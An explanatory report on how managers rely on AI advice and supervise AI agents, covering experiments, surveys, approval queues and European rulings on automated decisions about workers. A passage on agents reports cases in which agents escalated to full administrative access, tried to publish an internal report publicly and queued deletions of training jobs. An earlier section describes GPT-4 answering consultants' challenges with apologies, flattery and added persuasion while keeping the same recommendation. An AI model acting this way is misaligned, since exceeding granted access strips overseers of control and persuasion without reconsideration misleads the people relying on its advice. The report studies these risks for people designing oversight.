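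The trust score also measured more than trust. It came from a questionnaire about recommendation systems that covers ease of use and interface quality, and most of the same questions made up the separate satisfaction score. The form may have been unpleasant to use, since people rated it below the middle of the scale even when its advice was right.

One result favours the chat. Chat users trusted bad advice less than good advice, while form users trusted both equally. Chat users also opened the list much more often when the advice was bad. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had better resolution, though it was still too high when every recommendation was wrong.

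### Explanations in a conversation

A second Delft experiment kept the advice the same and changed how people could ask about it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each, such as income and credit history. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Participants first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI system that was right about seven of the ten applicants, and could change their answers.

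The experiment had five groups. The first saw the advice with no explanation. The second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including which facts had mattered most and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the advice. The third could get the same explanations by pressing buttons in a scripted chat. The fourth group's scripted chat also steered them towards the three facts they had called most important when deciding alone. The fifth typed questions to a chat built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which chose among the same explanations and reworded the results.

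| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions overall | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the advice when it was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

The last two rows cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. There were only two possible answers, so in each of these cases either the first answer or the advice was right.

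The largest drop in the bottom row is between no explanation and the dashboard. Explanations in any form made people more likely to give up a correct answer. This supports the worry, familiar from expert systems, that a good explanation can persuade people of a wrong conclusion. Presenting the same explanations in a scripted chat instead of a dashboard made no significant difference in this experiment.

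People with the GPT-4 chat gave up correct answers significantly more often than people with the dashboard. The difference between GPT-4 and the scripted chat was not significant. That comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the wording, but GPT-4 users could also ask whatever they liked, and they took longer over the task. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the experiment. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, so the 11% figure is rough.

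Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and any of the chats, although the paper's abstract credits the conversational interface with higher trust. The GPT-4 group tended to report slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations. It also followed wrong advice most often, which a company that relied on a trust questionnaire would not have detected.

Gupta and colleagues found a large gap in trust, perhaps because their questionnaire covered ease of use, while He and colleagues used one designed to measure trust in automation. In the Pisa and Brunel experiment, too, managers were no more willing to act on a chatbot's information alone than on a dashboard's.

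To explain the overreliance, He and colleagues suggest an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. GPT-4 users were worse than the other groups that received explanations at naming the facts that most affected the system's output. At Tapestry, a similar overconfidence seems to have led employees to reject good advice. People who feel they understand a system may therefore rely on it too much or too little, depending on whether the explanation gives them a reason to agree or something to argue with.

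### Executives forecasting a share price

Neither Delft experiment used managers. The best-known evidence about them comes from an experiment with about 300 managers and executives, which Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) described in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*.

The participants looked at recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia and privately forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to discuss the share in small groups. The others could consult ChatGPT but, according to Dataconomy, were told not to talk to colleagues. Everyone could then revise their forecast.

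People who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while people who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers contributed to the result.

The experiment cannot separate that explanation from the effect of the answers' quality. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models forecast share returns too optimistically and project past trends too far into the future, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse over short periods. Nvidia's share price had risen a great deal, so a model with this fault would have produced an optimistic forecast.

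Suppose a share has risen from $100 to $110 in a month. A manager forecasts $112 for the next month, sees the model's forecast of $121, and revises halfway toward it, to $116.50. If the price turns out to be $108, the manager's error has grown from $4 to $8.50. The same would have happened if the $121 had appeared in a plain table. Testing whether the conversation mattered would require a third group that sees the model's forecast on a dashboard.

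The ChatGPT group not only used ChatGPT but also missed a discussion in which people who had made their own forecasts could compare them. And because everyone forecast the same share, how much optimism hurt accuracy depended heavily on how Nvidia happened to perform during the study. The result gives companies a good reason not to replace discussion among colleagues with a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that managers trust a chatbot because it converses.

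### When a challenge brings more persuasion

Managers can object to an answer in a conversation, which they cannot do with a chart. This should help them catch mistakes if the system reconsiders its answer when questioned. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) objected to a system's answers. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes their work with 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The whole study included 244 consultants, according to Stackpole (2026).

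The researchers examined all 4,339 prompts from the 72 consultants and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, the reply typically contained more figures to support it. If the consultant pressed further, the replies added apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. If the questioning continued, the replies used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that consultants could receive large amounts of analysis they had not asked for.

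An apology followed by the same recommendation is particularly misleading. Suppose a manager objects that a forecast leaves out returned goods. The system might reply, "You're right, and I apologise. Taking returns into account, Brand B is still the strongest choice", and show a new table. The manager may think the calculation has changed when only the text around it has. Some users in the Pisa study tested a chatbot by challenging its answer to see whether it would change. On this evidence, an answer that stays the same after a challenge is not much more likely to be right.

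The study shows how the dialogue form and the wording can work together, since each objection lets the system reply with more persuasive text. It does not measure the effect of either, which would require a comparison with consultants who received the same analysis as a fixed report. The recorded replies also do not show how many consultants changed their minds because of them.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a single correct answer. If it does not, some of what the researchers call persuasion may have been a fair defence of a reasonable choice. A newer model might also give different results, since it could correct itself more readily or argue more persuasively for its mistakes.

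Other evidence from BCG suggests that whether consultants should have resisted GPT-4 depended on the task. In a 2023 experiment, consultants who used it for business problem solving, which was beyond the model's abilities at the time, performed 23% worse than consultants without it. On a creative task within its abilities, about 90% of participants improved, and they did best when they did not change its output. The advice to challenge every answer would have helped with the first task only if the challenges had worked, and could have slowed consultants down and made their work worse on the second.

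### What managers say about their trust

Surveys reach far more managers than experiments do, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. Charter, a work research and journalism company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers in August 2026. Peck (2026) reported the results for Axios in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*. According to a summary of that report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026), 32.8% of senior leaders, 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of other staff said they trusted AI more than their own judgement.

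The difference between leaders and managers is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between both groups and other staff is too large for that. All respondents already used AI at work, in companies with at least 100 employees, so the figures don't cover leaders who avoid it. Press accounts differ on what the question covered. ПРАЙМ describes trust in AI over one's own judgement in general, while Sabah's *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?*, a Turkish report of the same survey, refers to critical decisions.

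In Britain, ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reported a survey of business leaders by Confluent, which sells software for moving data between systems in real time. Of the leaders surveyed, 46% relied on AI more than on colleagues' advice, and 70% second-guessed their own judgement when it conflicted with AI. Futurism reports that the 70% was 140 people, which implies a sample of about 200.

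Confluent's commercial interest shows in other questions, such as one in which 91% said they would be more confident in AI if it used real-time data. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (2026) also reports that 65% felt decisions had become less collaborative. If accurate, this is more worrying than the headline figures, because the executives forecasting Nvidia's price gained so much from talking to each other.

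Two other surveys give the opposite impression. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports one by Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs. Lichtenberg (2025) describes another, conducted by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services and sponsored by the automation company Workato and by Amazon Web Services.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 503 senior leaders who use AI | They trust AI more than their own judgement | 32.8% |
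| Confluent | About 200 UK leaders | They use AI to make most of their decisions | 62% |
| Resume Now | More than 1,000 US workers | They turn to their own or other people's judgement before AI | 97% |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | 603 business and technology leaders | Their company fully trusts AI agents to run core processes alone | 6% |

These answers do not necessarily conflict. A sales director would fit all four rows if she first thought about a price herself, asked a chatbot before deciding, trusted its figure over her own, and still refused to let software change prices unsupervised. "Using AI to make a decision" could also mean anything from asking for a summary to accepting a recommendation without reading it.

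None of the surveys measured reliance. To measure the sales director's reliance, a company would have to record the price she chose on her own, the chatbot's price and the price she finally set. Stated trust is still somewhat informative, because people in the loan experiment who reported more trust also tended to follow the advice more, including when it was wrong. But the group that gave up correct answers most often did not report the most trust.

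High trust is also reasonable if the system is more accurate than the leader. Charter's researchers attribute leaders' answers to "cognitive offloading", the use of technology to reduce mental effort, and one of them, Brian Elliott, points to the pressure on leaders to answer many questions at once. Leaders may also ask AI more often about subjects outside their own expertise, where trusting it over themselves could be justified. The survey results are consistent with all of these explanations.

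### Which remedies work

Remedies for overreliance, like explanations, need judging on good and bad advice alike. Take 100 decisions on which a manager and the system disagree, and suppose that one of the two is always right. If the system is right in r of them, then

right decisions = s × r + k × (100 − r)

where s is how often the manager switches to right advice and k is how often the manager keeps a right answer against wrong advice. The loan experiment gives rough values for both. With the GPT-4 chat, s was 0.48 and k was 0.11, while with no explanation they were 0.35 and 0.57. If the system is right in 70 of the 100 cases, the manager ends up with about 37 right decisions using the chat and 42 without it. If it is right in 90, the chat gives 44 and its absence 37. At these rates, removing the chat would improve decisions only while the system was right in fewer than about 78 of the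 disagreements.

A common proposal is to ask managers for their own judgement before showing them the system's advice. The loan and forecasting experiments both did this with every participant, and people still followed bad advice, so the step is not enough by itself. It may have reduced the problem, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately. A more certain benefit is that it records the manager's initial judgement, so a company can later check whether switching to the chatbot's answer helped.

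He and colleagues cite better results for "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt people, for example with a delay, so that they think about the advice before accepting it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that these features reduced overreliance. The chat that steered people back to their own reasons had a similar aim but did no better than the ordinary scripted chat, so reminding people of their reasons apparently did not make them defend those reasons.

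General warnings have worked poorly. In BCG's 2023 experiment, even participants who had heard that GPT-4 could be wrong did not challenge its output. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found in 2022 that a tutorial on a system's limitations did reduce overreliance. A manager who has seen a sales chatbot confuse gross and operating margin knows to check for that error, which they would not learn from hearing that "AI can make mistakes".

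Another proposal is for the system to state how uncertain it is. This can help only if the stated uncertainty is accurate, and Chen and colleagues found that language models gave ranges for share returns that were too narrow. Suppose a model forecasts a share price of $105 to $115 with 90% confidence, but such ranges contain the actual price only 60% of the time. A manager who relies on the forecast would prepare for a 10% chance that the price falls outside the range, when the chance is 40%. For a routine forecast, a company could compare past ranges with past results and show managers how often the ranges were right instead of the model's stated confidence.

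Links to the evidence behind an answer would let managers check it outside the conversation, away from further persuasive text. The housing experiment shows a limit of this approach. Everyone could open the full list of houses, but when the advice was bad, chat users made more than a third of their choices without doing so. Links are therefore likely to work better if the evidence appears beside the answer, or if managers have to open it before approving an expensive decision. None of these experiments tested linked evidence, and people may take a link as a sign that someone has checked the answer.

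Dialogue can help reduce excessive trust when it makes advice easier to check. He and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others on TalkToModel, a system that lets people question a predictive model in ordinary language. Most participants preferred it to the alternative, and they performed better with it. In the loan experiment, only people with the scripted chat adopted correct advice significantly more often than people with no explanation. Both systems answered questions about a separate model's prediction, whereas consultants in the BCG study had to ask GPT-4 to justify its own recommendation.

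The BCG researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral wording, and using a second language model as a "judge" to criticise the first one's answers. Walsh reports this advice without test results. A judge would help more if it made different mistakes from the first model. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the judge flags 14 of them along with 16 right ones. A manager who investigates all 30 flags will find 14 errors. If the judge has learned from similar data and makes most of the same mistakes as the first model, it might flag only 4 of the 20 wrong answers. The manager might then trust the other 16 more because they had passed a check.

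## What can a manager still control when the system acts and asks only for approval?

A wrong answer in a chat does no harm until a manager acts on it. An agent is software that takes a series of actions in other systems to reach a goal, so it can place an order itself. In 1997 the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes publicly debated how much people should hand over to such software. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, and Maes, who led a research group on software agents at MIT, defended delegation. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debate.

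Shneiderman wanted people to understand what was on the screen and predict what the system would do, because then they would take responsibility for the result. He showed a chart that plotted the ages of about 4,700 young offenders against the number of days staff had taken to decide on a treatment plan for each. Many cases were well above the 25-day limit. His team took some odd lines on the chart for a software bug until they clicked on them and found groups of young people brought in on the same day for possessing drugs. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to look for a pattern that nobody had expected.

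Maes argued that people had too much to keep track of and had to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she would still want a mechanic to do it. Her group had built Kasbah, a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their owners. Sellers set the limits, and their agents haggled within them. A seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and hold out on price until near the end.

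Maes and Shneiderman partly agreed about what users need from automated software. Maes said that agents still needed a good interface and that users had to be able to understand and bypass them. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as the controls in a car engine do, as long as users can predict what it will do. They differed over responsibility. Shneiderman thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents led people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. Maes thought people should be responsible for their agents in the same way as for any other software.

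Maes also said that she had concentrated on uses where mistakes did little harm. A bad sale on Kasbah lost someone a few dollars, so it was much easier to justify delegating that sale than a company's purchasing.

### From advice to action

A manager who buys supplies for a chain of shops could give an agent a goal, such as keeping the shelves full during the summer sale, and limits, such as a list of approved suppliers and a budget of $100,000 a day. The agent reads the stock records, forecasts demand, asks suppliers for quotes, picks one and fills in the order. It then either waits for approval or sends the order and records it. A pricing agent could work the same way with a minimum profit margin as its limit, and a scheduling agent with a maximum number of hours.

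An approval screen usually shows only the last of these steps. By the time the manager reads "300 units from supplier B at $4.10", the agent may have dropped supplier A because it took more than an hour to answer an email. The manager can reject the order but has no reason to ask about supplier A. To control that choice, the manager would have to set a rule for it beforehand or see the rejected quotes beside the order.

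Large companies are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

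An organisation counts towards these figures if it is scaling agents in even one business function. Respondents most often reported this in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so the figures don't mean that 40% of large companies let agents buy stock or set prices. But advanced manufacturers did report using agents in supply chains and inventory. The share of respondents who said AI of any kind had contributed to operating profit stayed at 37%.

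### An approval queue

If the purchasing agent proposes 400 orders a day and the manager spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Suppose four of the orders (1%) are wrong, and errors are spread evenly across order sizes. Reviewing only the largest 10% of orders takes 20 minutes, but the manager will see an average of 0.4 of the four errors.

That looks like a better use of the time once the orders' prices are considered. The table uses assumed averages of $2,000 for the largest 40 orders and $50 for the other 360, and it counts all the money spent on a wrong order as wasted.

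| Orders | Review time | Wrong orders expected | Loss expected without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 40 | 20 minutes | 0.4 | $800 |
| Other 360 | 3 hours | 3.6 | $180 |

The largest orders contain only a tenth of the errors but account for 82% of the expected loss, so they are worth reviewing. Reviewing the rest saves at most $60 an hour, which may be less than the manager's time costs.

Price is only a rough guide to harm, since a cheap missing part can halt a factory, and errors may not be spread evenly. A better queue would rank orders by

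expected loss = chance that the order is wrong × cost if it is

If the system ranked approval requests by expected loss, a $300 order from a new supplier with a 10% chance of being wrong would rank above a routine $2,000 order with a 1% chance, since the expected losses are $30 and $20. The company would need records of past errors to estimate those chances.

### Approving by habit

All of this assumes that a manager who looks at a wrong order will notice the mistake. The best evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to supervise agents in large numbers. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask permission before each command it runs. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe to approve, so that rate doesn't prove users are careless.

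Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous approval request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

A manager who caught 13.6% of errors would find, on average, about 0.5 wrong orders out of the four after reviewing all 400. If the manager reviewed only the 40 largest orders and caught every error in them, they would find 0.4 on average, in a tenth of the time.

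The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a manager responsible for a budget would probably do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers added little to that check, refusing only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

People reviewing real work may also become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who reviewed changes that agents had proposed to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

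Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers with good reason to approve more would still have inspected the code as closely. But reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the code had fewer faults. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule out that the agents had improved.

A company can test how well its managers catch bad orders by putting a few that it knows to be wrong into the queue and counting how many they catch. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having someone else check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rate alongside the defects found later.

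Asking for approval less often and earlier may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. They may disagree with plans more often, so this doesn't prove they read plans more carefully. Still, a manager is more likely to question "buy all cleaning products from supplier B until September" than to notice the same decision spread over 60 separate orders.

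### Limits, samples, logs and reversal

Approval depends on the manager's attention at the moment of decision. The other common controls depend on it less, but they do different jobs.

| Control | What it prevents | What it detects | What it can undo | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Any order the manager rejects | Errors visible on the screen | Nothing, since the order has not gone out | Errors the manager approves |
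| Spending limit | Spending above the limit | Attempts to exceed it | Nothing | Wrong orders below the limit |
| Sampling afterwards | Repeats of an error, once someone fixes the cause | Widespread errors | Nothing by itself | Most rare errors |
| Log | Nothing | The cause of an error someone is looking into | Nothing, but it shows what to undo | Errors nobody looks into |
| Reversal | Nothing | Nothing | Orders the supplier has not yet shipped | Whatever has already been used or sold |

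A limit on each order does not limit the total. If the agent can spend up to $500 at a time without approval, 400 orders of $499 come to $199,600. The manager needs a cap on total spending as well, and has to consider how long a mistake could continue:

largest possible loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

An agent that can spend $5,000 a day with a new supplier could waste $35,000 before anyone notices if the account is checked only once a week. Checking it daily would limit the loss to $5,000 without restricting the agent further.

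Checking a sample of an agent's orders usually reveals widespread errors but can miss rare ones. If 4 of the day's 400 orders are wrong, a random sample of 40 has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. If 40 are wrong, the chance is about 99%. The sample has to be random, because a manager who checks only the largest orders would never discover that the agent misreads pack sizes on small ones.

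After finding such an error, the manager needs a log to trace it. In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*, Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire lists what the log should record: who or what started the action, the evidence behind it, the tools involved, what changed, and which checks it passed. If a shop receives 1,200 bags of flour instead of 100, the manager needs these details to see that the agent ordered 100 boxes of 12, and to find every other product that comes in boxes.

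How much an undo button can fix depends on what has happened since the action. A manager can restore yesterday's price in a second, but customers who bought at the wrong price keep their goods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. It classed 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about three of the manager's 400 daily actions would be irreversible, and approving those individually would take less than two minutes.

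The share of irreversible actions is probably higher in purchasing. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's data were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, whereas an agent that emails suppliers couldn't take back what it sent. Anthropic also used its own model to classify the actions. It still seems sound to reserve approval for actions the manager can't undo, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even when its automatic check is on.

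### Watching instead of approving

Claude Code users tend to give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and typically lasted about 45 seconds.

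Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but now step in when something goes wrong instead of checking every step. This is plausible, though the figures could partly reflect harder tasks, on which people interrupt more. Interruptions also aren't always corrections. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

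Managers may find this kind of supervision harder than programmers do, because a programmer can watch the work and test the code before anyone uses it. An automated purchasing agent may run overnight, and the manager cannot test an order before it arrives.

An agent that stops to ask questions helps a manager who isn't watching. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This protects the manager only when the agent detects that something is unclear. If "100" could mean bags or boxes and the agent simply assumes bags, the manager doesn't get a chance to correct it through a question.

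Agents can also pursue a reasonable goal by means that nobody authorised. Anthropic describes cases in which its automatic check stopped agents that its own staff were using. When one person asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A third tried to stop many running programs at once and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

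Limits have to cover how the agent works as well as what it spends. A purchasing agent that has to find 500 chairs by Friday might sign a one-year contract because that gets the fastest delivery. If the manager writes "do not sign contracts" in its instructions, the manager is still relying on the agent to follow them. It is safer to give the agent an account that can place single orders but cannot sign contracts.

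### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide, apparently from a 1979 IBM presentation, with the warning that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. An approval step seems to respect that rule because a person has accepted every order, but it is less certain that the person feels responsible for those orders.

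Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that distances people from the consequences of their actions. They see symbols on a screen instead of the people affected, and they may feel that the computer is in charge. People tend to feel less responsible for a task they share with a group, and Cummings thought the computer could in effect become another member of that group.

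She supported the point about distance with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 70% refused when they could see the other person, but only 35% refused when that person was out of sight. Her own cases were mostly weapons and medical devices, including the Patriot missile system, whose operators had ten seconds to veto an engagement. She argued that the moral buffer exists but had not tested the idea on managers. A mild version is easy to imagine in an office, where a manager may click "approve" beside "end contract, supplier 0417" with less thought than if they had to telephone the supplier's owner.

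Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested part of the idea in *Don't blame me*, where 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and the software left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever participants chose. People with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while people with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

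A manager who sees a single recommendation and an "approve" button is in a similar position to a participant with one available action. The participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Adding a second option might not give managers more control, as Faas and colleagues warn that pseudo-choices could make people feel responsible without giving them real control. Feeling responsible did not make people more accurate here either. The group with one action decided faster and made fewer mistakes, because the software always left the right action available until the last emergency.

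Having to justify a decision may do more to prevent excessive trust in automation than feeling responsible for it. Cummings cites a flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who had to account for their performance made fewer errors from trusting the automation too much. For an agent's queue, companies that require a reason for an override but not for an approval put the requirement on the wrong choice, because it makes approving easier. They could instead ask managers to explain a few randomly chosen approvals each week.

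Many companies have not decided who should do the explaining. ITPro reports that in a 2025 survey by Asana, which sells work management software, a third of 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. It also cites a Wharton business school report that found a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. Someone at these companies may still answer for an agent's errors, since a purchasing manager could be responsible for a bad order without a special title.

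Shneiderman gave an example of how to divide the blame. During one of the 1997 debates, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman accepted some of the responsibility because he had not explained the camera. He thought the photographer might accept some too, as might the manufacturer, because the camera's design gave too little feedback.

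A company can agree on a similar division of responsibility before an agent makes a mistake. Whoever set the limits could answer for an order that sensible limits would have stopped, and the team that runs the software could answer for an order that exceeded the limits set. The approver could answer for errors they had the information and time to catch. An approver with 400 orders an hour has nine seconds for each, less than the Patriot operators had.

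## What must managers be able to see and change when software decides about workers?

If a manager approves a bad dismissal, the worker may lose their income, whereas goods from a bad order can often be sent back. Lawmakers have therefore begun to limit how much of a decision like dismissal a company can leave to software. These limits apply to algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work in assigning, monitoring, rating, disciplining or dismissing workers.

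Suppose software in a parcel warehouse compares each packer's speed with a target of 75 parcels an hour. One packer handles 488 parcels in an eight-hour shift, or 61 an hour, and the software recommends a written warning. But the label printer was broken for two of those hours, and the packer averaged about 81 an hour over the other six. A manager whose screen shows only "61, target 75, warning recommended" can reject the warning but has no reason to.

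### What managers told the OECD

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, conducted for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Managers said whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool, from software that allocates shifts to software that penalises poor work. The table uses figures from the OECD's summary to show the share of firms with at least one tool of each type.

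| Type of tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructs workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitors workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluates workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

The definition is so broad that a firm counts as a user even if its software only records working hours, so these figures do not mean that software disciplines workers at most firms. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had tools that penalise poor performance and 23% had tools that reward good performance. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, notes that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan.

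Of the managers who used these tools, 60% said their decisions had improved, citing more information, faster decisions and more freedom to decide. But nearly two thirds reported at least one problem. The most common, mentioned by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong. Some 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share thought the tools did not protect workers' health well enough.

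The answers about decision quality are weak evidence, because the survey did not check the decisions and people in the what-if experiments often overrated their tool. The answers about accountability are harder to dismiss, since managers should know whether anyone has told them who answers for a mistake. Nearly 90% said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers, so having one evidently does not ensure clear accountability. The OECD calls for more research on whether these measures work.

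### When a human review is only symbolic

The most important European rule on such decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance when such a decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

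Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies could try to get around it by having someone click "approve". European data-protection authorities advised in 2018 that token approval would not be enough. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Uber drivers went to court over whether people were meaningfully involved in decisions to close their accounts. According to BDK Advokati, a law firm, Uber used software with dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, then two members of its risk team handled the case and had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this process as meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

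On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had deactivated three of the four drivers by automated means alone because the human review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as translated by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. An account in the AI Incident Database, written from the drivers' side, adds that staff in Kraków made the decisions without hearing the drivers and that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. WageIndicator's *April 2023 - Uber / Drivers* reports that Uber also gave no examples of cases in which a conversation with a driver decided the outcome.

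The District Court relied on Uber's description of the two-person procedure, while the Court of Appeal, considering the same procedure, wanted evidence of what the reviewers had contributed. In the warehouse, two managers who each read "61, target 75" and press "approve" would agree with each other but add nothing to the software's decision. One manager who asks the packer what happened, looks up the printer fault and cancels the warning has made their own decision.

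The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, and it did not set a minimum time or qualification for a review. A company with a similar procedure might win if it kept better records. Those records would need to show what each reviewer looked at, how the worker replied and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed with the software. A log containing only the time of each approval would probably help the worker more than the company, especially if the approvals were seconds apart.

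The same court decided two linked cases about what Uber and its competitor Ola had to tell drivers about their data. Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earnings profile" and how the company allocated journeys (WageIndicator's *April 2023 - Ola / Drivers*). Such scores and profiles fed into automated decisions about work and pay, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. According to the legal scholar Metikoš (2023), the court largely granted the drivers' requests and did not let the companies withhold the information as trade secrets. In October 2023 Uber incurred a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

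In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a much larger fine, about €825 million, on Uber over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the authority treated both temporary and permanent suspensions as decisions that required human involvement. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber replied that most suspensions were brief, that a person reviewed every permanent deactivation for fraud, and that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. Uber has appealed, so the fine may be reduced or overturned.

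If the authority's view stands, companies would need to involve a person before a block on a worker's account takes effect. That would make it risky for employers to use the many systems that block an account immediately and ask a person to review it later. By then the worker has already lost a day's or a week's income, and restoring the account does not return the lost working time.

### When someone else's score settles the decision

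A manager may also receive a score from an outside company and sign the decision personally. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, dealt with this situation in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA declined to give details, arguing that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

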